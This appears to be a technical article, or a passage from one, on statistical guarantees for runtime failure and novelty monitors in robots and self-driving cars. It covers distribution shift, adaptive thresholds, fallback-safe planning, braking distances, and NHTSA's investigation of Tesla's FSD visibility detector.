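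Robots that work as a team also have correlated errors, because they exchange measurements and react to one another. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore combine the errors of all robots of one type into a single score per mission and count missions, not robots, as calibration data. Suppose five robots fly six missions together and the team sets its safety margin at the largest of the 30 errors. If the errors were independent, the team could be 96 percent confident that the margin covers at least 90 percent of future errors. If all five robots always have the same error within a mission, there are only six independent errors, and the confidence is 47 percent.

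Conditions can also drift after calibration. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) study robot arms run by vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. In one set of simulated tasks, moving the camera by 3 centimetres and turning it by 3 degrees raised the share of failed runs from 26 to 47 percent. They chose the size of each change to bring the failure rate close to 40 percent, so the figures don't show how harmful typical drift is. But a passing person could easily bump a camera that far.

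An update to the driving network can change which inputs the system fails on, as Terrosi and colleagues found. If the detector uses the network's features, the same update can also change the novelty scores.

The robot's own behaviour can also cause this mismatch. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. Suppose calibration shows that pedestrians keep close to their predicted paths, and the planner responds by driving faster and passing closer. The calibration data then no longer describe the pedestrians the car will meet. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the safe plan depends on how people behave and their behaviour depends on the plan.

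A detector's alarms can also make deployment data differ from calibration data. If a team calibrates with the alarm disconnected and then connects it to the brakes, the car will slow down in unfamiliar scenes and spend more time in them, so it will record a larger share of high-scoring frames than it did in calibration.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If a team knows how conditions have changed, it can give more weight to the calibration inputs that have become more common. The weight of an input is the density ratio

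w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x),

and the estimated failure rate in the new conditions is Σ wᵢFᵢ / Σ wᵢ over the accepted calibration inputs, where Fᵢ is 1 if the system failed on input i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 90 percent of the accepted calibration frames show clear weather and 10 percent show fog, and the car moves to a coast where each makes up half. A clear frame gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a foggy one 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the system fails on 0.1 percent of clear frames and 2 percent of foggy ones, the failure rate in calibration was 0.29 percent, and reweighting gives the correct new rate of 1.05 percent. The new estimate is less precise because it depends mainly on the few foggy frames. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 weighted frames give only as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

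The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the system is as likely to fail on any given input as before. It also needs calibration data for every kind of input the system meets in deployment. If the calibration drives contain no dogs, p_cal is zero for images of dogs and the ratio is undefined. The formula still returns a number, but with no dog frames to weight more heavily, that number describes only the new inputs that resemble the calibration data.

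Even where the ratio exists, someone has to estimate it. A common way is to train a classifier to tell new images from calibration images and convert its output into odds. With camera images, the classifier often separates the two groups too easily, because a different season or a slightly different lens may be enough to distinguish them. Nearly all calibration frames then get a weight close to zero, and a handful determine the result. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list the need for additional estimators as a drawback of existing methods.

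Reweighting the calibration data to correct a detector's false alarm rate can also stop it from flagging inputs on which the system fails. The weighted conformal p-value counts every frame, including the new one, by its weight. Suppose the 99 calibration frames from the example, 90 clear and 9 foggy, have a total weight of 95, and a new foggy frame with weight 5 scores higher than all of them. Its ordinary p-value is 1/100, so a detector with a target false alarm rate of 2 percent flags it. Its weighted p-value is 5/(95 + 5) = 0.05, so the detector accepts it. This is reasonable if the car can drive in fog, because fog is normal where the car now operates. But the same formula makes any input harder to flag if it is much more common on the road than in calibration, even if the system fails on it.

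### Bounds that allow for a limited shift

Robust methods require a limit on how large the shift between the calibration and deployment distributions can be, but not its form. A common measure of the shift's size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

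If a conformal method covers the true answer with probability 1 − α on calibration-like data, and the new distribution is within a distance ρ, then

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) proves this for a method that stops optimisation software early, but the argument is general. Covering the true answer is an event, and by the definition of ρ, no event's probability can fall by more than ρ. If coverage was 95 percent and ρ = 0.1, it remains at least 85 percent. Once ρ reaches 0.95, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

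A team can compensate by calibrating more strictly, for instance at 98 percent if it wants 95 percent after a shift of 0.03. This works only while ρ is smaller than the permitted error rate, which is a severe restriction for the rates that matter in a car. For the conditional guarantee, the corresponding bound on the deployed failure rate among accepted inputs is

R ≤ ε + ρ/a,

where ε is the certified rate and a the share of inputs that the detector accepted in calibration. (The division by a is necessary because a shift over all inputs can fall entirely on the accepted ones.) With 1 percent of novel inputs on the road, ρ can be as large as 0.01. For a = 0.95 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is then 0.0106, or 106 times the certified rate. The earlier mixture calculation for the same car gave about twelve times, because it used known values for the detector's miss rate and the system's failures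 on novel inputs. The robust bound has to allow for a detector that accepts every novel input and a system that fails on all of them.

Showing that ρ is small is as hard as calibrating again. To rule out a new kind of input that makes up 1 in 10,000 frames, a team needs about 30,000 independent frames from the road. If the team also knows the correct answers for those frames, it can compute a new bound and doesn't need ρ.

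Other distances measure how far errors can grow instead of how many inputs are new. If the error in a pedestrian's forecast position grows by at most r metres between calibration and deployment, the planner can add r to its safety radius and keep the full coverage. The larger radius leaves the vehicle less room on the road, and the guarantee still depends on knowing r.

### How planning studies justify the limit

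*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) obtains r from data. It assumes that conditions vary with a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how forecast errors depend on this quantity and produces synthetic calibration errors for the current conditions. The planner then adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

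The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles headed for goals progressively further to the side. The generative model was trained on five of these environments, and the observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The target was for both obstacles to stay within their predicted regions from start to finish in 90 percent of runs. When the regions came from a single fixed set of calibration data, a car that planned its whole path at the start often violated the safety distance. Using synthetic data without the extra margin still led to some violations. With the margin, the regions met the target in all ten environments and there were almost no violations. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions, even when the predicted regions were wrong.

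Rahaman and colleagues concede that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions, or from a formula that uses the model's errors on such runs. For conditions without data, they pool runs from the most similar known conditions. Pooling is plausible in their test, where four of the five environments left out of training lie between two that were included. It would not work for a dog that runs into the corridor, because the obstacles' sideways speed does not help predict the dog.

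Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address the shift that the robot itself causes. Their planner works in episodes. In each, the robot carries out one plan many times and records how far other road users stray from a fixed forecast, which gives a radius q that covers at least 90 percent of runs. Before it changes the plan from π to π′, the robot enlarges the radius to

r′ ≥ q + β · ‖π′ − π‖,

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest change in the control inputs and β limits how far the others' paths can move in response. Since the new plan itself depends on r′, they use a second constant, κ, which limits how much a change in the radius can move the others' paths. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the smallest safe choice is

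r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with six small drones, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 metres. The measured q was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates it was about 1 metre. The proof that the radius converges doesn't cover this case, because it requires κ below 1/3. The experiment also doesn't show that the correction makes flight safer, since all the methods compared avoided every collision because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. Each of the five other drones has its own radius, which covers it in at least 90 percent of runs, and the method uses the largest of the five. In the worst case, that radius covers all five drones at once in only half of the runs, although the observed coverage stayed above 90 percent.

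The effect of the robot's own behaviour is much clearer in their simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, and does so faster as the car gets closer, but the forecast does not account for this reaction. When the team calibrated the radius of the predicted region without an interacting car and then kept it fixed, the pedestrian stayed inside the region in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90 percent. Coverage also fell close to zero in the early episodes when they recalibrated after each episode without the correction for the next plan. The corrected method met the target throughout. These coverage failures are not collisions, because a pedestrian who leaves the region by stepping away from the car is not in danger.

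The weak point of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method is its assumption that a small change in the car's behaviour causes at most a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's path, with β as the limit on that ratio. But a person at the kerb either goes or waits, and a slight difference in the car's speed can change that decision, leaving the two possible paths metres apart a few seconds later. A β large enough for such cases would make the radius too large for driving in a city. Developers can estimate β from data, but then the guarantee depends on having observed the most sensitive pedestrians. Cherenson and Panagou's method for robot teams has the same structure and also assumes that a limit on the sensitivity is available before each update.

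Some studies report results under shift without stating any limit on the shift. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) adds a conformal safety filter to a learned controller that holds the airspeed of a simulated F-16. Beirami and Islam calibrated the filter in normal conditions, then changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, and added noise, delays and a sudden change in the target speed. The filtered controller kept the speed within the required band in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for the unfiltered controller and 15 for a simple limit on throttle changes. They describe this as "a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift". However, their calibration procedure makes a larger margin for shift optional, and without a stated limit on the shift, no theorem applies to the changed aircraft. The evidence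 is the 20 runs, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Thresholds that adapt to outcomes

Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about the size or kind of shift. They move the threshold after each outcome, so that errors in one direction lead to corrections in the other. Jadhav and colleagues use such a rule for a monitor that gives each run of a robot arm a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the highest score M in the run exceeds a threshold τ. After each successful run, the rule replaces τ with

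τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if there was a (false) alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target false alarm rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After N successful runs, the total change in τ is ηN times the difference between the observed false alarm rate and α. But τ can't move far. Above 1 it causes no alarms and so falls, and below 0 it causes constant alarms and so rises, which confines it to a range of length 1 + η. Therefore

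|observed false alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN).

For η = 0.05 the right side is 21/N, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successful runs. This holds for any sequence of scores, even if an adversary chooses them.

But the bound applies only to the long-run average. If τ starts at 0, the monitor could raise false alarms in 23 successful runs in a row and then none in the next 207, for a rate of exactly 10 percent. In the simulations, the false alarm rate over whole sequences of runs was between 8.2 and 8.9 percent, close to the target, but it was between 19 and 37 percent in the stretches where dim light and recoloured objects occurred together.

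Clustered errors are worse when the method controls the rate of collisions or wrong forecasts. A delivery robot that makes 500 trips a year with an average error rate of 1 percent may make all five errors in the same foggy week. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because an average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment.

A bound on false alarms also guarantees nothing about detection. As with a fixed threshold, the bound would hold even if the scores were random, because the calculation above uses only the alarms in successful runs.

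The share of failures a monitor flags depends heavily on which runs are used to update its threshold. In one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues' monitor flagged 94 percent of failing runs when they updated the threshold only after successes, but 29 percent when they updated it after every run. Both figures include alarms that came very late in a run. Updating after every run holds the share of all runs with an alarm at 10 percent, so if a third of the runs fail, even a perfect monitor can flag only 30 percent of the failures.

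The method updates the threshold τ using the outcome of each run, which can't be observed if an alarm stops the robot. In the simulations, alarms never interrupted a run. If a deployed robot stopped at every alarm and updated τ only after the successes it observed, those successes would all be runs without an alarm. Each would lower τ by 0.005, and false alarms would never raise it. A threshold of 0.5 would reach zero after 100 successes, and nearly every later run would end in an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unobserved outcomes and have tested it only on recorded runs.

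### A failure monitor after an unannounced switch

These repairs all adjust a threshold, a radius or a bound, but leave the score unchanged. Jadhav and colleagues show that the score itself can stop working. They used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four VLA models, with each run judged a success or failure by a person. They replayed the recorded observations through the original model to recover its internal features, and kept only tasks where the movements it produced on replay closely matched the recorded ones.

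Each test sequence began with 15 runs of one task, 10 to train the monitor and 5 to calibrate it. After the remaining runs of that task, the sequence switched without warning to a different task or, in a few cases, to another version of the policy for the same task. Every task had its own fine-tuned VLA model, so switching tasks changed both the scenes and the network whose features the monitor used.

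They measured the monitor by its AUROC within each task, which is the probability that a failing run reaches a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task. The frozen monitor, which never changed after training, averaged 0.62 on its original task. After a switch, it averaged 0.536, only slightly better than chance. For the model π₀, however, the monitor was equally weak before and after the switch, at 0.58.

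Moving the threshold cannot fix a detector whose scores no longer separate failing runs from successful ones, because it does not change the order of the scores. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that flags 10 percent of failing runs also flags 10 percent of successful ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more failures raises the false alarm rate by the same amount. A team could still recalibrate and get a valid bound on the failure rate among accepted runs, but that rate would be no lower than without the monitor.

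Jadhav and colleagues instead update the score. Their monitor is a small network whose last layer computes a weighted sum θᵀz of 130 numbers, z, at each step of a run. After every run, they choose new weights that minimise (apart from two minor terms)

Σ over past runs of [average of (y − θᵀz)²] + a‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and θ₀ contains the original weights. The last term keeps the new weights close to the old ones until enough outcomes have accumulated. The other layers stay fixed, so the update takes only a few milliseconds on a small computer.

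| VLA model | Runs | Frozen monitor | Full reset at the switch | Last layer refitted after each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π₀.₅ | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π₀ | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The refitted monitor had a higher AUROC than the frozen one for all four models. For three of them, Jadhav and colleagues had committed to this comparison before they saw the results. The full reset is a fairer baseline than the frozen monitor, because operators usually know when a robot's task or software changes. The refitted monitor also had a higher AUROC than the full reset, by an average of 0.044, though the researchers made this comparison only after they knew the main results.

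An AUROC of 0.656 is still low. If the scores of failing and successful runs followed normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor with a 10 percent false alarm rate would miss 76 percent of failures at this AUROC. It would miss 88 percent at an AUROC of 0.536, and 90 percent if it flagged runs at random. There are no measured miss rates from the real runs for comparison, because a conformal threshold for 10 percent false alarms needs at least nine successful calibration runs, and each sequence had only five calibration runs.

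The improvement also comes late. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the refitted monitor had 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Like the cost-based detector of Farid and colleagues, this monitor has to observe failures in the new conditions before it can warn of them. Refitting does some harm when nothing changes. Before the switch, the refitted monitor averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one.

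Another option is to run a statistical test for drift, in effect an out-of-distribution detector for the calibration data, and retrain the monitor when the test reports a change. In all six sets of simulated tasks, this gave a lower AUROC than leaving the monitor frozen. In the set where the test's timing was examined, it typically reported the change 17 runs late, and each reset discarded what the monitor had learned. On the real arms, the test reported a change for only one of the four VLA models, because it needed 30 runs as a reference and the sequences had only 15 before the switch.

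In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues tested a simple novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance of each run's features from those of earlier successful runs. Computing it required no failure data. In one set of tasks, the score predicted failures better than the refitted monitor, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.748. In another, its AUROC was 0.663, below the frozen monitor's 0.707. How well novelty predicted failure therefore depended on the tasks, and a team could find out whether the score was reliable for its own tasks only by collecting failures under the new conditions.

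## Whether the alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe

A conditional guarantee covers only accepted inputs, so it holds whatever the car does after an alarm. Safety on the flagged inputs depends on the fifth premise, that an alarm leads to safety in time. If the detector accepts 9,500 of 10,000 inputs and the failure rate on those is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of silent failures is 0.95. If the fallback goes wrong on 1 in 100 of the 500 flagged inputs, it adds an expected 5 failures, more than five times as many as the guarantee allows for.

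### The last moment at which braking works

A car travelling at speed v and braking with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 900/12 = 75 metres. If the detector first flags an obstacle 30 metres ahead, its output for that frame is correct and a test that counts frames will record a success, but the car will still hit the obstacle at about 23 m/s (84 km/h).

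If τ seconds pass between the alarm and the start of braking, a car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. The table gives this distance for brakes that respond immediately, for a half-second delay, and for a driver who takes two seconds to look up and take over.

| Speed | No delay | Half a second | Two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m | 13 m | 28 m |
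| 20 m/s | 33 m | 43 m | 73 m |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 90 m | 135 m |

An alarm at 30 metres is early enough in every column at 10 m/s and in none at 20 m/s. The same detector can therefore be adequate on a side street but give its alarm too late on a highway.

Per-frame detection rates do not measure whether the alarm comes in time. At 30 m/s and 30 frames a second, the car moves one metre per frame, so an obstacle that comes into view at 120 metres appears in about 120 frames. The car needs 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 45 frames. A detector that flags every frame from 70 metres onwards catches 58 percent of the frames but is always too late. Another that flags a single frame at 100 metres misses 99 percent of them, yet it stops the car with 25 metres to spare if one alarm is enough to apply the brakes. Real detectors probably tend to flag obstacles late, because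 a distant object covers few pixels and changes the novelty score very little.

The useful measure is the share of encounters, not frames, in which no alarm comes before the fallback stops working. A team can't calculate it from a rate per frame alone. If a detector has a 10 percent chance of flagging each of the 45 early frames, it gives a timely alarm in 99 percent of encounters when its results are independent across frames, but in only 10 percent when it gives the same result for every frame of an encounter. At highway speed, a car can travel up to 30 metres during the delay of less than a second that Cai and Koutsoukos reported for their emergency brake.

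### Switching to the worst case

SODA-MPC, the crosswalk controller with a guaranteed false alarm rate, has one of the more carefully designed fallbacks. After an alarm, the car ignores its forecast of the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of the reachable set, every position the pedestrian could get to at an assumed top speed. At 3 m/s, this set is a disc with a radius of 3 metres after one second and 9 metres after three, which is enough to block most streets. The car recomputes the set from the pedestrian's latest position each time it replans.

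The fallback depends on two stated conditions. The designers must know a maximum speed for everyone nearby, which Contreras and colleagues reasonably consider realistic for pedestrians, and the car must observe where everyone is. The second condition is harder to meet. Their detector looks for strange behaviour by pedestrians the car has already located, so the fallback takes those locations as correct. A dog that the perception network labels "road" has no location and therefore no reachable set, so the car would plan its cautious manoeuvre as if the dog were not there.

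The switch to the cautious controller can also fail. The normal controller's constraints cover only the pedestrian's forecast path, so they don't ensure that the car stays far enough away for the cautious controller to find a solution when it takes over. If the car is passing close to someone who was expected to stand still, that person's reachable set may already touch the car.

Contreras and colleagues compared five controllers in 20 simulations each. SODA-MPC had no collisions, even when the pedestrian ran at the car. When pedestrians crossed normally, it got past them in 60 percent of runs, and some of the other runs ended with the car waiting for the pedestrian to finish crossing. A version that always relied on the forecast got past in 70 percent but collided with pedestrians who ran at it. An earlier method that adds a margin around the forecast also collided with them, because its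 designers had calibrated the margin on ordinary behaviour. A version that always used the reachable set never collided but consistently failed to reach its goal. Switching between the two controllers therefore helps, although 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Contreras and colleagues add that the fallback may be too conservative in crowds.

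### Planning so that a fallback always exists

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses the switch to a fallback. Its introductory example is a delivery drone that navigates over a city by camera. If its perception network fails, the drone should land, but landing immediately could put it in a tree or on a busy road. The planner therefore has to prepare before the alarm comes.

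They begin with a recovery set, a group of safe states that the robot can stay in without its perception network. Let g(x) be the measurements that remain accurate when the network fails, π_R a simple control rule that uses only those measurements, and w a disturbance such as wind. A set X_R of safe states is a recovery set if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every possible w,

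where f gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is in such a set, because it needs no obstacle detector to stay out of trouble.

At every time step, the planner computes a normal plan that heads for the goal and a fallback plan that uses only g(x). The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every possible disturbance and every perception error within a chosen tolerance. Both plans must begin with the same control input, so the drone can still follow the fallback plan after carrying out that input. If an alarm comes at the next step, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner computes two new plans. If the drone can't reach a recovery set from a course, the planner has to slow it down or choose another course.

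Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe as long as the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault, meaning the first step at which the error exceeds the tolerance. After a fault, the planner may be starting from a false position, and a fallback plan that starts there is worthless. This gives the detector an exact deadline. To calibrate it, they collect whole trajectories, take the novelty score at the first fault in each, and set the threshold from those scores. Because each trajectory supplies only one score, correlation between successive frames does no harm. With k trajectories that contain a fault, and a setting δ,

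P(no alarm by the first fault | a fault occurs) ≤ δ + 1/(k + 1) + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the situations at the first fault in calibration and in deployment. Apart from that last term, the bound has the same form as the one by Luo and colleagues for misses among known dangers. The probability that the robot breaks any safety constraint during a whole run has the same upper bound.

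This result is stronger than any of the guarantees on a detector alone, because it extends to the robot's safety. It holds even for a poor novelty score, which would only cause more false alarms. However, the team has to collect trajectories that contain a fault. It needs at least 20 of them for a total risk of 5 percent and at least 10,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. With fewer, the monitor will flag everything. Like the earlier conformal bounds, this one holds on average over calibration sets.

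Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tightly bound the TV term without further assumptions. They show that it disappears if the environments stay the same and the team collects its calibration data with the same planner, using a supervisor that knows the true state and triggers the fallback at the first real fault. Collecting data this way also accounts for the alarm changing what the robot encounters, but it doesn't help with kinds of faults that never occurred in the calibration runs.

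In one of their two drone simulations, a drone uses vision to land, and the vision fails after 1.5 seconds. The recovery rule is to level out and climb. The drone aborts the landing when its planner has kept this option open, but crashes when its planner assumes that vision is reliable. In the other simulation, the drone must cross a strip of ground representing a busy road, with safe landing zones on either side. It slows down near the road and stays within reach of the first zone until it finds a way across that keeps the second within reach. When the planner instead waits until a fault occurs to look for a landing place, the drone comes down on the road. Both simulations use a perfect monitor, so they test the fallback but not the alarm.

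Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm in a flight simulator, with an aircraft that used a camera to taxi down a runway. The network that estimated the aircraft's position had been trained on clear mornings. When it began to rain, the estimates deteriorated at once, and without a monitor the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. They report that their calibrated system guaranteed safety with few false alarms, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than were used to train the network.

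Applied to a car, the principle amounts to a speed limit. If a detector reliably flags unknown obstacles only within D metres, the car can keep emergency braking available by obeying

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

If D is 30 metres, the delay is half a second and the brakes are the same as before, the speed v can be at most 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Beside a row of parked vans, D is the distance to the nearest gap from which a dog could run out, so the limit is much lower.

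### When the fallback needs the failed sensor

This method depends entirely on the measurements g(x) being accurate at all times. For the drone, these are orientation and velocity, which come from internal sensors, so a misleading image cannot affect them. Many fallbacks on the road are not independent of the images in this way. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that a fallback, such as handing over to a person, is always safe.

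| Fallback | What it needs after the alarm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in the lane | Working brakes and enough distance | The obstacle is too close, or the traffic behind can't stop |
| Pulling over | A free shoulder and a clear path to it | The same cameras have to find both |
| Avoiding reachable sets | The position of every road user | An undetected road user has no reachable set |
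| Handing over to the driver | An attentive driver who can see the road | The driver is looking elsewhere, or fog hides the road from the driver too |

Braking in the lane needs the least information, which is a strong argument for it, but a stopped car is not in a recovery set if other traffic is still moving in that lane. The condition that caused the alarm can also make stopping more dangerous. If the car stops because fog obscures its cameras' view, the same fog can keep drivers behind from seeing that it has stopped.

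A separate sensor makes the alarm and the fallback less likely to fail together, but the remaining distance may still be too short to avoid a crash. Errors in the driving network could not disrupt the laser-based brake that Terrosi and colleagues tested, but with two seconds to act, the brake still failed to prevent many of the crashes.

### An emergency brake and a detector on one computer

The detector's running time is part of the delay. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied an emergency braking system in which an object detector and an OOD detector share a small embedded computer. The two run one after the other, and either can trigger the brakes. At four images a second, they have 250 milliseconds to process each image. If either runs out of time, the system discards its work without acting on it.

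Larger input images help a network find objects or recognise unusual scenes, but they take longer to process and leave less time for the other network. If an obstacle appears just after one image is taken, the next may come 250 milliseconds later, and processing it may take another 250. At 30 m/s, the car travels 15 metres in that half second.

Yuhas and Easwaran chose the image sizes, the type of OOD detector and both thresholds together, so as to minimise

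risk = 3 × P(hazard and no braking) + 1 × P(braking and no hazard).

The weights are based on the judgement that a missed hazard can cause a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The dataset contains 50,000 images of simulated city driving with different amounts of added rain, and images with more than 10 percent rain count as out-of-distribution.

| System | Images per second | Object detector's image | OOD detector's image | Processor use | Risk |
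|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector only | 4 | 192 × 192 | none | 93% | 0.634 |
| Both | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66% | 0.274 |
| Both | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92% | 0.210 |
| Both | 5 | no workable design | no workable design | n/a | n/a |

At four images a second, the best combination gave the object detector a smaller image than it used when running alone. A team that tuned the object detector first and added the OOD detector afterwards would have missed this design. The risk fell by 67 percent. (The paper's figure of 42.3 percent is the difference between the two risk values.) Autoencoder detectors that rebuild the whole image did worse than a type that only compresses it, because they missed too many deadlines. Five images a second would have suited a faster car, but the computer could not process them that quickly.

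These results are good evidence for designing the two parts together, but much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be on a road. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that the calculated risk is valid only if the test data contain the same mix of rare cases as real driving. They also treat successive images as independent, which they concede is unrealistic.

The definition of a hazard matters at least as much. In their test, any image that contains a vehicle or a pedestrian calls for emergency braking. Such images are common in a city, so the system has few chances to brake needlessly. If only 1 image in 1,000 called for braking, missing every hazard would add 0.003 to the risk, while a false alarm rate of 5 percent would add 0.05. Disconnecting the detector would then give the lowest risk under the same formula.

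### Five thousand false alarms for each real one

Novel inputs are rare on most roads, so most alarms are false. If 1 frame in 100,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95 percent of novel frames and 5 percent of familiar ones, 100,000 frames produce on average 0.95 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 5,000 is real. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames take less than an hour.

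A car cannot brake hard 5,000 times an hour, and no driver would keep responding to a warning that was false that often. Stopping for every alarm would greatly reduce the car's availability, and the needless braking would cause collisions. The team therefore has to reduce the false alarms, but each way of doing so weakens the safety argument.

To make half of the alarms real, the team would have to raise the threshold until the false alarm rate fell to about 1 in 100,000. At that threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores, like detector B in the earlier comparison, would miss 97 percent of novel frames.

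Another option is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, requiring five would reduce false alarms from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3 million, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s would travel only 4 metres during the four extra frames. But a false alarm usually has a cause, such as an odd shadow or a wet road, that lasts longer than five frames. Waiting for it to pass may take seconds, and the vehicle travels 30 metres every second.

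A car can also respond to an alarm more gently, such as by showing a message on the screen instead of braking. This makes false alarms tolerable, but it also makes real ones easier to ignore. Safety then depends on the driver responding to a real alarm after learning from thousands of false ones to assume that nothing is wrong.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

US officials are now scrutinising the fifth premise in a case that involves late alarms, shared cameras and a human fallback. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. This is a runtime monitor, but not necessarily an OOD detector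 in the strict sense, because glare and fog may be common in its training data.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one fatal.

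NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. A detection that comes too late could still count as a success if the detector is scored by the number of frames it classifies correctly.

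Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system again failed to detect that its perception was impaired or detected it too late for the driver to react. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A safety argument most needs to exclude cases like these, where the condition that impairs perception also goes undetected by the monitor and the driver has no reason to intervene.

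Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, though not necessarily by preventing them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In its opening summary for this stage, published under the same title, NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about the detector both before and after the update. It also lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

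The nine crashes show that such a monitor can fail in ordinary glare and airborne dust, with no unusual object on the road. A miss rate cannot be calculated from them, because NHTSA selected the cases for being crashes and nobody has published how often the detector gave a timely warning. The miss rate would be about 0.1 percent if the detector gave a timely warning in 9,000 comparable situations, but 50 percent if it did so in only nine. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla has published no statistical guarantee for the detector, so the crashes do not refute one.

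Crash figures for the whole fleet can't supply the missing evidence. Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for its cars driven manually with active safety features, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Even if the comparison is fair, it averages over all conditions, so a detector that failed in every dust storm would hardly change the figures.

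In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the regulator, NHTSA, asks Tesla for more specific numbers on each step of the delay. For each condition in which FSD hands control back, Tesla has to state the time from when the view becomes obscured to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision whether to disengage, from first detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. At highway speed, the car travels 30 metres during each second of this delay, before the driver has begun to react. For every crash, Tesla also has to give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

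Other questions concern false alarms. NHTSA wants the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detector, along with their thresholds. It asks for every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and for any resulting change in the share of real cases detected. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA does not say in the letter that false alarms were the reason, but one would expect a quieter alert from a team under pressure to reduce them.

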